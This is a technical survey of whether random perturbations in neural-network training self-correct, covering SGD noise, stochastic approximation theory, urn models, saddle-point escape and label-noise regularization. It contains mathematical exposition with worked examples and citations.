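# Whether random perturbations in learning systems correct themselves

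## What counts as a perturbation, a correction and an accumulation

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Chance affects almost every stage of training and use. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, the computer rounds its sums, and the finished system may pick its outputs partly at random. Each of these is a perturbation, meaning a random deviation that the designer did not choose.

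After a perturbation, training may exert a restoring force, which pushes the system back towards its starting point and grows with the deviation. If nothing acts on the deviation, further random perturbations add to it and the system drifts. Each step may also multiply the deviation by more than one, which is called amplification. All three happen in ordinary machine learning, sometimes in the same system at the same time.

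### Training by small, noisy steps

*Deep Learning* (Higham and Higham, 2018) explains training with a network small enough to describe in full. The network takes the two coordinates of a point on a map and assigns the point to one of two categories, such as sites where drilling found oil and sites where it did not. It has 23 weights and learns from ten labelled points. Its loss measures how wrong it is, as the average over the ten points of the squared distance between its output and the right answer. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, so moving every weight a small amount against its slope lowers the loss.

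Large systems have far too many examples to compute the full gradient at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random batch of examples instead:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

Here w(t) stands for the weights after t updates, g(t) for the gradient on the current batch, and η for the step size, or learning rate, which scales each update. The batch gradient equals the full gradient plus an error that depends on which examples the batch contains. This error averages to zero over all possible batches, so *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) calls the batch gradient an unbiased estimate. Higham and Higham point out that a single update may still fail to lower the overall loss, even when the step size is very small.

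Training can both create a deviation and shrink it, even in a system with a single weight. Suppose the system must find the number w that best fits data made up of 2s and 4s in equal number. The loss on an example with value v is ½(w − v)², its slope is w − v, and the best value of w is 3. Suppose w is already 3 and the step size is 0.1. If the next example is a 4, the update moves w to 3.1, and the loss over the whole data set goes up. The following update shrinks that deviation from 0.1 to 0.09, and also adds 0.1 if the new example is a 4 or subtracts 0.1 if it is a 2.

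### Where chance enters, and on which clock

*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) identifies five sources of randomness in image generators. Four are part of training: the starting weights, the order of the examples, the fresh noise that this kind of training injects at every step, and irregularities in the arithmetic when several processors share the work. The fifth is the random noise from which the finished network produces each picture. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) includes two others: random alterations of the training examples, such as flipped images, and random operations inside the network. A system that learns from rewards also has noise in the rewards and in its own trial actions.

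Most of these draws come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the random seed, so experimenters can vary one source while holding the others fixed. The exception is noise from arithmetic. A computer rounds after each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order of the terms, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. Summers and Dinneen could not seed this noise in the software library they tested; they could only switch it off, which made the operations about 15% slower. This noise is why papers differ on whether training is repeatable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that training with fixed seeds for starting weights, data order and image alterations gives the same network every time. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports identical predictions from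 repeated runs on an ordinary processor, but on graphics processors the weights of supposedly identical runs diverged within 100 steps.

The example of the image generators also shows the difference between training time and running time. During training, the weights change, and each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. At running time, the weights stay fixed while the system produces a sequence of outputs; in a rollout, each output becomes part of the next input. A perturbation of the weights affects every later use of the system, while one that occurs at running time normally ends with the sequence in which it arose. No gradient acts at running time, so whether the system recovers from a bad output depends on how its existing weights respond to an unusual input.

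Dufour and colleagues measured how much scores vary between training runs and between repeated draws from one network. They trained 25 image generators with the same recipe, drew ten sets of images from each, and scored every set by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated images with those of real ones. The average scores of the 25 networks had a standard deviation of 0.438, against 0.137 for repeated draws from one network. Drawing more sets from one network gives a more precise estimate of its own average, but it doesn't show what a second training run would have scored.

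### One recursion, three regimes

Let x(t) be the size of a deviation after t steps. The simplest description of its fate is

x(t+1) = r · x(t) + noise

where the noise is a fresh random number at each step, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. The one-weight system above is an exact case: x is the distance of w from 3, r is 0.9, and the noise is plus or minus 0.1.

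When r is between −1 and 1, old noise fades and the variance settles. The lecture notes *Autoregressive Processes* derive its value from the fact that a step leaves a settled variance unchanged. Each step multiplies the variance V by r² and adds s², so V = r²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1−r²). When r equals 1, the noise adds up without fading, and the variance after t steps is t·s². When r is above 1, the deviation grows exponentially, and the oldest noise counts most because more steps have multiplied it.

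These formulas give the figures below for s = 0.1 and 100 steps. The last column adds a constant push of 0.01 per step to the noise.

| r | What remains of a single deviation of 0.1 | Spread (standard deviation) from noise | Average offset from the constant push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000003 | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.05 | 13 | 41 | 26 |

In the top row, correction makes each deviation fade, but new ones replace it, so a spread of 0.23 remains for as long as the noise lasts. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes SGD at a constant step size as a sampler "bouncing around", which settles only as the step size falls.

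In training, one SGD update with step size η multiplies a small deviation by r = 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the loss. In a flat direction, where changing the weights leaves the training loss unchanged, h is zero and r is 1. On a ridge, where the loss curves downwards, h is negative and r exceeds 1. For example, a curvature of −0.5 with a step size of 0.1 gives the 1.05 in the table. Too large a step also makes deviations grow. In the one-weight system, a step size of 2.05 makes r equal to −1.05, so each update overshoots the target and leaves the weight farther away on the other side.

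Identifying the regime from data is harder than the formulas make it look. *A unified study of explosive processes* (Badreau and Proïa, 2026) uses the usual names for the regimes, stable, unstable and explosive, where "unstable" means a coefficient with an absolute value of exactly 1. It notes that the standard tests are not always reliable, because a coefficient of 1 is hard to distinguish from one close to 1. With r = 0.99 and the same noise as before, the spread is 0.30 after ten steps, against 0.32 for r = 1. After 10,000 steps it is 0.71, against 10. A short experiment can therefore fail to reveal a weak restoring force, or make drift look like stability.

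In a real network with many weights, r differs between directions and changes as the weights move. The recursion also holds only for small deviations. A growing deviation eventually reaches a region where the loss has a different shape. The system may then settle in another basin of attraction (the set of starting points from which a system moves to the same end state), in which case the deviation stops growing but has not been corrected.

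### Noise that leans, and deviations that cost nothing

So far the noise has had no preferred direction. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a small constant push c. When r is below 1, the average moves to c/(1−r), so the restoring force limits the offset but doesn't remove it. When r is 1, the offset grows as t·c, while the spread from the noise grows only with the square root of t. In the example, the two are equal after 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps the offset is 100, ten times the spread.

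Rounding is a practical example. *Stochastic Rounding 2.0, with a View towards Complexity Analysis* (2024) describes George Forsythe's finding that rounding errors in long calculations were sometimes biased in one direction and accumulated unexpectedly. He proposed rounding at random, so that 0.7 becomes 1 70% of the time and 0 otherwise, which is correct on average. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) tests this on sums of up to 6,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, in a 16-bit format. Above 2,048, this format can represent only every second whole number, so under ordinary rounding, adding less than 1 leaves the total unchanged and all the errors have the same sign. Random rounding did worse on short sums but reduced this problem on long ones. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces a sudden, extreme rise in the loss of a small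 language model to rounding errors biased in one direction. Training became stable again after a change to the calculation removed the bias.

The other distinction is between deviations that change the objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, and deviations that don't. The objective can correct only the first kind. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct overall factor is 6. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 give identical outputs and identical loss, and the gradient is zero at both, so if noise moves the model from one to the other, the objective doesn't move it back. If noise changes the product to 6.1, the loss rises and the gradient moves the product back towards 6. Similarly, if training scores only a model's final answers, changes in how the model reaches them don't affect the score until they alter an answer.

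Dufour and colleagues found something close to this when they repeated one training run 24 times with all seeds fixed, so only arithmetic noise differed between runs. The weights typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size, yet the FID scores had a standard deviation of just 0.047, less than the spread from redrawing images. FID is a test score, not the training loss, so the result does not show that training corrected anything. It does show that a deviation can be small in the score but not in the weights, so anyone claiming self-correction has to say which quantity they mean.

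### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 20, and a model answers it four times. If it gives 23 every time, the whole error is bias, the part that is the same on every attempt. If it gives 17, 23, 17 and 23, the average is right and the whole error is variance, the part that changes between attempts. The mean squared error is 9 in both cases. If it gives 21, 21, 25 and 25, the average is off by 3 and the answers each differ from the average by 2, so the mean squared error is 3² + 2² = 13. In general, mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance. Averaging many attempts removes the variance but not the bias.

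An attempt can be a new training run or a new answer from the same trained model. The classical use of the formula compares copies of a model from separate training runs. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) keeps one trained model fixed, questions it repeatedly, and calls variance's share of the total error error-incoherence. A model that always repeats its answers has no variance in this sense, but it can have a great deal in the classical sense if it would have learned different answers from another seed.

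### Three meanings of conflicting behaviour

Models from different training runs may make conflicting predictions. Summers and Dinneen trained image classifiers with an accuracy of about 90%. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 10.7% of the test images. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* calls such disagreement churn. It matters to someone who replaces a model with a retrained copy, though each copy may be consistent on its own.

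A single model may also contradict itself across attempts. In an example from Hägele and colleagues, Anthropic's language model Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time it was asked the same question about its own disconnection.

Finally, a model may consistently work against its objective. Hägele and colleagues identify bias with this steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But "objective" can mean either the training loss or what the designers wanted. The gradient can push a model back when it departs from the loss. If the loss itself misstates what the designers wanted, training holds the model to the wrong behaviour and undoes perturbations towards the intended behaviour.

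### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem applies to any system that meets its assumptions, but large networks often do not meet them. Disturbing one training run and comparing it with an untouched copy isolates the effect of a single perturbation. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) used this method and found that tiny changes early in training drive otherwise identical runs apart, and that the effect weakens rapidly as training goes on. Repeated runs with different seeds show how much the end results vary, but not when the variation arose. Records of large runs cover the systems people actually use, though usually without an undisturbed copy for comparison. Experiments with feedback can measure growth directly, but only in the loop the experimenter built. In a finished model, researchers can measure variance by repeating a question, and bias wherever a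 right answer exists, but neither measurement identifies the chance event in training that caused it. Arguments about goals extend to systems that nobody has built yet, and they depend on premises about restoring forces that only the other kinds of evidence can check.

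## Convergence theorems for learning with shrinking steps

At a fixed step size, the one-weight system with its 2s and 4s never settles. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the noise dies out and the weight settles. *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) began the theory of such procedures, called stochastic approximation. This theory gives the strongest guarantees of self-correction available, but under assumptions that real training often violates.

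### The Robbins–Monro scheme

Suppose an experimenter wants to find the dose at which half of all subjects respond to a drug, and each trial shows only whether one subject responded. Robbins and Monro start from a guess x(1) and update it after every trial:

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n) · (α − y(n))

Here y(n) is 1 if the subject responded and 0 if not, α is the target rate of 0.5, and a(n) is the step size. A response lowers the next dose and a non-response raises it. Responses become more frequent as the dose rises, so on average the update moves the dose, from either side, towards the one that gives the target rate. SGD has the same form, with the batch gradient as y and zero as the target.

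The step sizes must have an infinite sum, a(1) + a(2) + …, and a finite sum of squares. Steps of a(n) = 1/n meet both conditions. In the system of 2s and 4s, they make w the average of the examples so far, and its typical distance from 3 is 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000. With a fixed step of 0.1, that distance settles at 0.23.

The first condition ensures that training can undo a starting error of any size. With a curvature of 1, a step of size a multiplies the deviation by 1 − a. If the steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they sum to only about 0.64, and the factors multiply to one half, so half of the starting error remains however long training lasts.

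The second condition limits the noise. Step n adds a(n) times a random error with mean zero, and the variances of uncorrelated errors add up. If each error has a standard deviation of 1 and a(n) = 1/n, the noise remaining after step 100 has a combined standard deviation of about 0.1, and after step 10,000 about 0.01. The accumulated noise therefore converges to a finite number, which need not be zero and differs from run to run. Whether this difference lasts depends on the restoring force.

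Robbins and Monro's proof follows b(n), the average squared distance from the target:

b(n+1) = b(n) + a(n)² · e(n) − 2 · a(n) · d(n)

The term e(n) is the average squared size of α − y(n), and d(n) measures the pull towards the target, weighted by the distance from it. The terms containing e(n) have a finite sum because the squared steps do and the responses are bounded. Since b(n) cannot fall below zero, the total correction must also be finite. But the steps sum to infinity, so d(n) must repeatedly come close to zero, and under Robbins and Monro's conditions it can do so only if the distance also comes close to zero. Since b(n) has a limit, that limit must be zero.

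### Two urns with the same noise

Pólya's urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever. In the simplest version of Friedman's urn, the extra ball has the other colour.

The share of red balls in either urn follows a stochastic approximation with steps of about 1/n, since each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills up. When the shares are equal, a draw moves both urns by the same amounts with the same probabilities, but the average movement differs once the shares are unequal. If 60% of the balls are red, Pólya's urn gains a red ball with probability 0.6, which leaves the expected share at 60%. Friedman's urn gains a red ball with probability 0.4, so its share falls on average.

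*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the limits for two urn models. The share of red balls in Friedman's urn always tends to one half. In Pólya's urn, the share also converges with probability 1, but to a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The same pattern appears after two draws, when two reds, one red and no reds each have a one-third chance.

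Exact formulas for the variance follow from the rules of the two urns. After n draws it is n/(12(n+2)) for Pólya's urn and 1/(12(n+2)) for Friedman's, which gives these standard deviations of the red share across many repetitions:

| Draws | Pólya's urn | Friedman's urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.264 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.286 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | 0.289 | 0.003 |

In Pólya's urn, the first ten draws account for 83% of the variance of the final share. Later draws change the share little, and nothing reverses the early ones. Economists call this lock-in. Convergence therefore does not prove correction, because the share in a single Pólya urn grows steadier over time, just as it does in Friedman's. An observer would have to run a second urn from the start to see that the value was due to chance.

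Pemantle's survey also covers a case where the condition on the squares fails. If each draw adds balls of the drawn colour equal to 10% of the urn's contents, the steps no longer shrink, and each colour's share tends to either 0 or 1 with probability 1.

### Replacing the noisy path with a smooth one

Most modern proofs use the ordinary differential equation (ODE) method, which Lennart Ljung introduced in 1977 and Harold Kushner and Dean Clark developed further in 1978. It starts by splitting each update into an average push F, which depends on the current position, and noise ξ with mean zero:

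x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n) · (F(x(n)) + ξ(n+1))

Next, we rescale time so that a step of size a(n) takes a(n) units. The first step-size condition guarantees that the total time grows without bound. With a(n) = 1/n it grows slowly, reaching about 10 units after 10,000 steps and 14 after a million.

Late in training, one unit on this clock contains many tiny steps, such as those from step 10,000 to step 27,000. Over that many steps the noise terms nearly cancel, leaving the average push. The path therefore stays close to a solution of dx/dt = F(x), and the gap over any fixed stretch of clock time shrinks towards zero as training continues.

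The limit of the process must therefore be a set in which one can get from any point to any other by following the equation, with arbitrarily small jumps allowed along the way. A single rest point, where F is zero, qualifies, and so does a closed loop. Benaïm, in *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (1999), and Vivek Borkar developed this part of the theory.

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every position, and that number falls along every path of the equation except at rest points. This rules out loops, because a path that returned to its start would have to climb back to its starting value. For gradient descent, the loss L is a Lyapunov function because its rate of change is −|∇L|², which is negative wherever the gradient is not zero. In Friedman's urn, the squared distance from one half is a Lyapunov function. In Pólya's urn, F is zero everywhere, so every share is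 a rest point and the equation does not determine which one the urn will reach.

Some learning systems have no Lyapunov function. Suppose one learner adjusts x to lower the product xy while another adjusts y to raise it. The equations are dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, so the point (x, y) circles the rest point at (0, 0) without getting closer.

Even when convergence is certain, it may be too slow to matter in practice. With steps of 1/n and a curvature of 0.1, about a quarter of the initial deviation remains after a million updates. Pemantle mentions a more extreme case, a version of Friedman's urn that gains 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other after each draw. The share of each colour still tends to one half. But at the convergence rate Pemantle gives, halving a deviation takes more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws as the urn has already had, so in practice the urn behaves like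 Pólya's.

### Why noise does not settle at unstable points

Some rest points are unstable, so small deviations from them tend to grow. Suppose someone repeatedly draws three balls with replacement from an urn of two colours, then adds one ball of the colour drawn most often. If x is the share of red in the urn, the chance of adding red is 3x² − 2x³. This equals x when x is one half, so the share stays the same on average. But if red has a small majority, the chance of adding red exceeds x, and the majority grows on average.

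*Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations* (Pemantle, 1990) proves that such a process has zero probability of converging to an unstable point if the noise is "sufficiently omnidirectional". In one dimension, this means that the noise near the point pushes in both directions, and its average strength stays above a fixed positive level. The majority urn satisfies this condition, so one colour takes over with probability 1.

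The proof shows that, at step n, the noise still to come can carry the process a distance of order 1/√n from the unstable point. From there the average push is outwards, and the remaining noise, also of order 1/√n, has a fixed chance of failing to bring the process back. The chance of escape therefore stays above a fixed positive level however large n is, but it would have to shrink to zero if the process were converging to that point.

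Training a network raises the same problem at saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Without noise, gradient descent that starts exactly on a ridge leading to a saddle can stop there. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015) adds a random vector to each gradient so that there is noise in every direction, and shows that training then escapes the saddle points with high probability. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) shows that training escapes with probability 1, provided the noise has a minimum average strength along every direction.

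Large networks may well violate that proviso. In *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that the noise may vanish near a rest point when a model has enough weights to fit all its data, and that with a finite data set it may cover only a few directions. In Higham and Higham's small network, for example, ten examples can produce noise in at most nine independent directions, but the network has 23 weights. Qiu and colleagues prove that SGD still avoids saddles with probability 1 under conditions on its path that do not require noise in every direction. The random starting point can also help avoid saddles, and Musat and Boumal (2026) study this for gradient descent with shrinking steps and no noise.

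These proofs are easy to get wrong. *Non-convergence to unstable equilibriums for continuous-time and discrete-time stochastic processes* (Raimond and Tarrès, 2023) corrects a 1996 theorem that at least eight later papers had applied.

Amplification is useful at a saddle because it gets training moving again, but it leaves the direction of escape to chance. In the majority urn, nothing favours red over black, so the early draws largely determine which colour dominates. Once one does, further draws maintain its lead on average.

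### Averaging the path

David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1991 independently proposed a way to remove more of the noise with little extra computation. Training uses steps longer than 1/n, and the final answer is the average of the weights from every step instead of the weights from the last step.

A quadratic loss with curvature h shows why this works. Let d(t) be the deviation from the best weight, η the step size and ξ(t) the noise, so that d(t+1) = d(t) − ηh · d(t) + η · ξ(t). Adding up n of these updates and rearranging gives

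average of d = (average of ξ) / h − (d(n+1) − d(1)) / (ηhn)

The last term shrinks as 1/n, which leaves the average noise divided by the curvature. In the system of 2s and 4s, with a fixed step of 0.1, the average of 10,000 successive weights has a standard deviation of about 0.01, as small as with the 1/n schedule, compared with 0.23 for the last weight alone.

On a loss that isn't quadratic, a fixed step can leave the averaged weights away from the minimum, so the theorems use steps that shrink, but more slowly than 1/n. Steps of n^(−0.6) meet both Robbins–Monro conditions and sum to more than 600 over a million updates, which is enough to remove the deviation that 1/n steps leave at a curvature of 0.1. Averaging weights also helps in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy demonstrations.

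Averaging past values does not create a restoring force in a system that lacks one. In Pólya's urn, for example, the share of balls of one color converges to a random limit, and the average of all past shares converges to the same limit.

### Where the assumptions fail

All of these results require noise that averages to zero. Suppose the loss is ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the best weight, and every gradient has a constant error b in addition to its random noise. The average update is zero where h(w − w*) + b = 0, so the weight converges to w* − b/h. Neither more steps nor averaging removes this offset. An error of 0.01 moves the limit by 0.01 if the curvature h is 1, and by 1 if h is 0.01.

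In a flat direction, a constant bias b can move the weight any distance, because the displacement is b times the sum of the steps and the first Robbins–Monro condition makes that sum infinite. The same condition lets training correct any starting error. After a million updates, a bias of 0.01 has moved the weight by about 0.14 with steps of 1/n, and by about 6 with steps of n^(−0.6). A fading bias is harmless if its size times the step size has a finite sum, which Pemantle's version of the theory explicitly allows.

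**Rare, very large errors.** Robbins and Monro assumed bounded responses and wrote that they did not know whether bounded variance would be enough. Later theorems allow bounded variance, and some allow infinite variance. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds u falls as u^(−1.5), so the errors have a finite mean but infinite variance. With steps of 1/n, an error must be at least n to move the weight by 1 or more. The chances of this add up to a finite number, so such jumps eventually stop. With steps of n^(−0.6), the chances add up to infinity, and for independent errors the jumps never stop, even though these steps satisfy both of the classical conditions. *Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) studies how step sizes and large errors interact, and notes that earlier results for infinite variance covered only a single variable with additive noise.

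The ODE method assumes that the weights stay bounded, which has to be proved separately. For example, the loss w⁴/4 has gradient w³ and its only minimum at zero. Gradient descent from w = 3 with steps of 1/n moves to 3 − 27 = −24 on the first update and to 6,888 on the second, whereas the smooth equation would go straight to zero. A theorem by Borkar and Sean Meyn guarantees that the weights stay bounded when the average push, viewed from very far away, points stably back towards the origin. For losses as steep as w⁴/4, *Taming Stochastic Gradient Descent*, by Apidopoulos, Lytras and Mertikopoulos, changes the update, under a condition that allows gradients to grow even exponentially.

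**Data that depend on the learner.** The simplest theorems assume that each example is drawn independently of the past. A system that learns by acting sees connected sequences of events, and its behaviour influences what comes next. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) extends the Borkar–Meyn theorem to data where each observation depends on the previous one. *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited* (2026) describes the harder case where the learner's current state also changes the probabilities of the next observation. The ODE method still works, but F at a given state must now average over the data that a learner in that state would encounter.

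Feedback from the learner to its data can weaken or remove the restoring force. Suppose the 2s and 4s are replaced by examples whose average is 3 + k(w − 3), so that a fraction k of the learner's deviation appears in its own data. The average push is then −(1 − k)(w − 3). Half of the restoring force remains at k = 0.5, none remains at k = 1, and deviations grow when k is above 1. Pólya's urn is the case k = 1, because the share is the running average of colours the urn itself generates, each with a probability equal to the current share. Feedback also magnifies the effect of a constant error, because the effective curvature falls to 1 − k. At k = 0.9, such an error moves the limit ten times as far as it would without feedback.

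**Constant step sizes.** In practice the step size often stays well above zero, so the jolts don't shrink either. *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) proves that in this case the long-run state approaches the target only as the fixed step size goes to zero. *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024) analyses the bias that remains when successive data depend on each other.

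Shrinking the steps also slows recovery from perturbations that strike the weights directly, such as memory faults. The Robbins–Monro scheme multiplies both the noise and the restoring force by the step size a(n), but a(n) does not scale down these direct perturbations. At a curvature of 1, a fixed step of 0.1 halves a deviation caused by such a fault in seven updates. With steps of 1/n, a deviation that arises after a million updates takes another million to halve. If a random jolt with a standard deviation of 0.001 hits the weight after every update, the spread stays at 0.0023 with the fixed step, but with steps of 1/n it reaches 0.58 after a million updates and keeps growing.

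## Theory of learning with a fixed step size

Many training runs keep the step size constant for thousands of updates. The effect of each disturbance then depends largely on the curvature of the loss. The weights can wander far from the minimum in gently curved directions but stay close to it in more sharply curved ones. If the curvature exceeds a certain limit, the updates themselves make deviations grow.

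### How far noise spreads a weight

Take a single direction in which the loss has curvature h, and let the gradient noise have mean zero and standard deviation σ. At step size η, the earlier recursion has r = 1 − ηh and s = ησ, so the long-run variance of the deviation, s²/(1 − r²), becomes

V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh))

The formula holds when ηh is between 0 and 2. The table below uses η = 0.1 and σ = 1, as in the system of 2s and 4s. The last column gives the average loss the noise adds, ½hV.

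| Curvature h | Factor r | Updates to halve a deviation | Long-run spread (standard deviation) | Average extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | never | no limit; 10 after 10,000 updates | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 693 | 2.2 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 7 | 0.23 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 7 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 19.9 | −0.99 | 69 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| 21 | −1.1 | never | no limit | no limit |

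In the table, as curvature rises from 0.01 to 1, the spread shrinks tenfold but the extra loss barely changes. A weight in a nearly flat direction can therefore end up far from the minimum without much effect on the loss. High curvature is more dangerous. As h approaches 2/η, here 20, each update overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side, so noise from earlier updates fades slowly and the loss climbs. At a curvature of 21, every update enlarges a deviation by 10%, so a deviation of 0.1 grows to about 1,400 after 100 updates.

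*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives the exact formula for any number of weights. The noise needs only a finite long-run variance and does not have to follow a bell curve. The paper also covers momentum, a common variant of SGD in which each update carries over a fraction of the previous one. According to its formula, a fraction of 0.9 raises the spread at h = 1 from 0.23 to 0.72.

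### The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck picture

Much of the theory replaces the separate updates with continuous motion. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treat SGD near a minimum as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the continuous-time counterpart of the recursion above. They assume that the noise follows a bell curve, that its variance is the same everywhere near the minimum, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. The weights then follow a bell curve around the minimum. Along any single direction, their variance is ησ²/(2h), so doubling the step size doubles the variance. Doubling the batch size halves it, because averaging over twice as many examples halves σ².

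This formula omits the ηh term from the exact formula's denominator. With the table's step size, it understates the variance by 5% at a curvature of 1 and by a factor of 20 at a curvature of 19.

The other assumptions can fail too. Mandt and colleagues say that training often violates them before the weights come near a minimum. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites a finding that two large image classifiers often did not satisfy the assumptions about the noise and the shape of the loss. The requirement of positive curvature also rules out flat directions.

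Within its limits, this theory supports a modest kind of self-correction. Noise keeps the weights moving, but they stay in the same valley for a very long time because the typical escape time grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier. If chance put the weights in a poor valley early in training, they will probably stay there if the steps are small.

### Batch noise in flat directions

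The top row of the table assumes that noise pushes the weight along the flat direction, but noise from random batches often doesn't. Suppose the loss on an example is ½e², where e is the model's output minus the right answer. The gradient on that example is e times the slope of the output with respect to each weight. If moving the weights in some direction doesn't change the output on any training example, the slope of the output in that direction is zero on every example. Every batch gradient then has no component in that direction, so there is neither a restoring force nor noise along it.

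The noise also shrinks as the model fits its data better. If a model fits every example exactly, e is always 0 and SGD stops moving it. The curvature usually stays positive at such a point, so Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, reject the common simplification that the noise variance is proportional to the curvature alone. For squared error, near a minimum with a small but non-zero loss L, they obtain a noise variance of about 2Lh/B in a direction of curvature h, where B is the batch size. *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) also describes noise that shrinks as the loss falls and concentrates in sharp directions.

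Substituting 2Lh/B for σ² cancels the factor of h, the curvature, in the denominator and gives V = 2ηL/(B(2 − ηh)). For small steps, this is about ηL/B in every curved direction. With a step size of 0.1, a loss of 0.1 and batches of 100, the standard deviation is about 0.01, whether the curvature is 0.1 or 1. The standard deviation is zero in an exactly flat direction.

The spread of 10 after 10,000 updates therefore requires noise from another source, such as rounding or a random vector deliberately added to the gradient. Even then, the weight decay used in many training recipes may limit the spread, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each update and so adds a small curvature. With a weight decay of 0.0005 and the table's noise, the spread levels off at 10 instead of reaching 100 after a million updates. This restoring force is weak, taking about 14,000 updates to halve a deviation,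 and it pulls towards zero regardless of the weight's value before the perturbation.

### Slow movement along the minima

Batch noise disappears when a model fits its data perfectly, but label noise does not. The trainer adds label noise by shifting each example's correct answer by a new random amount every time the example is used. The weights then keep moving in a consistent direction, even though the noise averages to zero.

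The two-factor model from the first section, which multiplies its input by a and then by b, shows how. Let the input be 1 and the right answer 6, and let label noise change the answer to 5 or 7 at random. If e is the difference between ab and the noisy answer, an update changes a to a − ηeb and b to b − ηea. Squaring and subtracting gives an exact rule:

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²e²) · old (a² − b²)

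Every error e, whether positive or negative, makes a² and b² more equal. The loss keeps the product ab close to 6, so the weights move along the curve of perfect solutions towards a = b ≈ 2.45. The sharpness on this curve is a² + b², which is lowest where a = b.

With a step size of 0.01 and a start at a = 1 and b = 6, a deviation of the product ab shrinks by half within two updates. Movement along the curve is far slower. After about 6,000 updates, a is near 1.4, b is near 4.4, and the sharpness has fallen from 37 to 21. After 50,000 updates, the sharpness is close to its minimum of 12. Halving the step size makes this movement take about four times as many updates, because the rule contains η².

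The training loss is constant along this curve, yet differences between starting weights fade. Runs that start at (1, 6) and (6, 1) end at the same point. A run that starts at (−1, −6) ends at the mirror image of that point, with both weights negative, so which branch a run reaches still depends on its starting weights.

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. Among the weights that fit all the data, label noise makes a point attractive only if it locally minimizes the average squared slope of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. In the two-factor model this quantity is a² + b². In one experiment, small networks fitted the same 12 points from different random starts. They learned clearly different curves without label noise but settled on simple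 ones with it.

In another experiment, SGD was used to reconstruct a 100 by 100 table of numbers with a simple hidden structure from 2,500 measurements. It soon fitted the measurements with or without label noise. The error on new measurements went to zero only with label noise, and this took much longer than fitting the original measurements.

The proof by Blanc and colleagues covers only on the order of η^(−1.6) updates of this movement. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extend the analysis to the order of η^(−2) updates, the scale on which the movement becomes substantial. At a step size of 0.01, these are roughly 1,600 and 10,000 updates, ignoring constants. Li, Wang and Arora also show that label noise produces a steady slide in the limit of small steps, whereas noise of equal strength in all directions adds a random walk along the minima.

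Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) prove in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on sharpness. The weight of the penalty is ησ²/B, where σ here is the size of the label noise, so it grows with larger steps and smaller batches. They tested this on an image classifier, ResNet-18, starting from two sets of weights that classified all the training images correctly but did badly on new ones. The first set came from training on all the data at every step and reached 76% on the test images. The second reached 48%, because the network had first memorised random labels. They then continued training with a fifth of the labels randomly flipped. The network matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD from the first start and came within one percentage point of it from the second.

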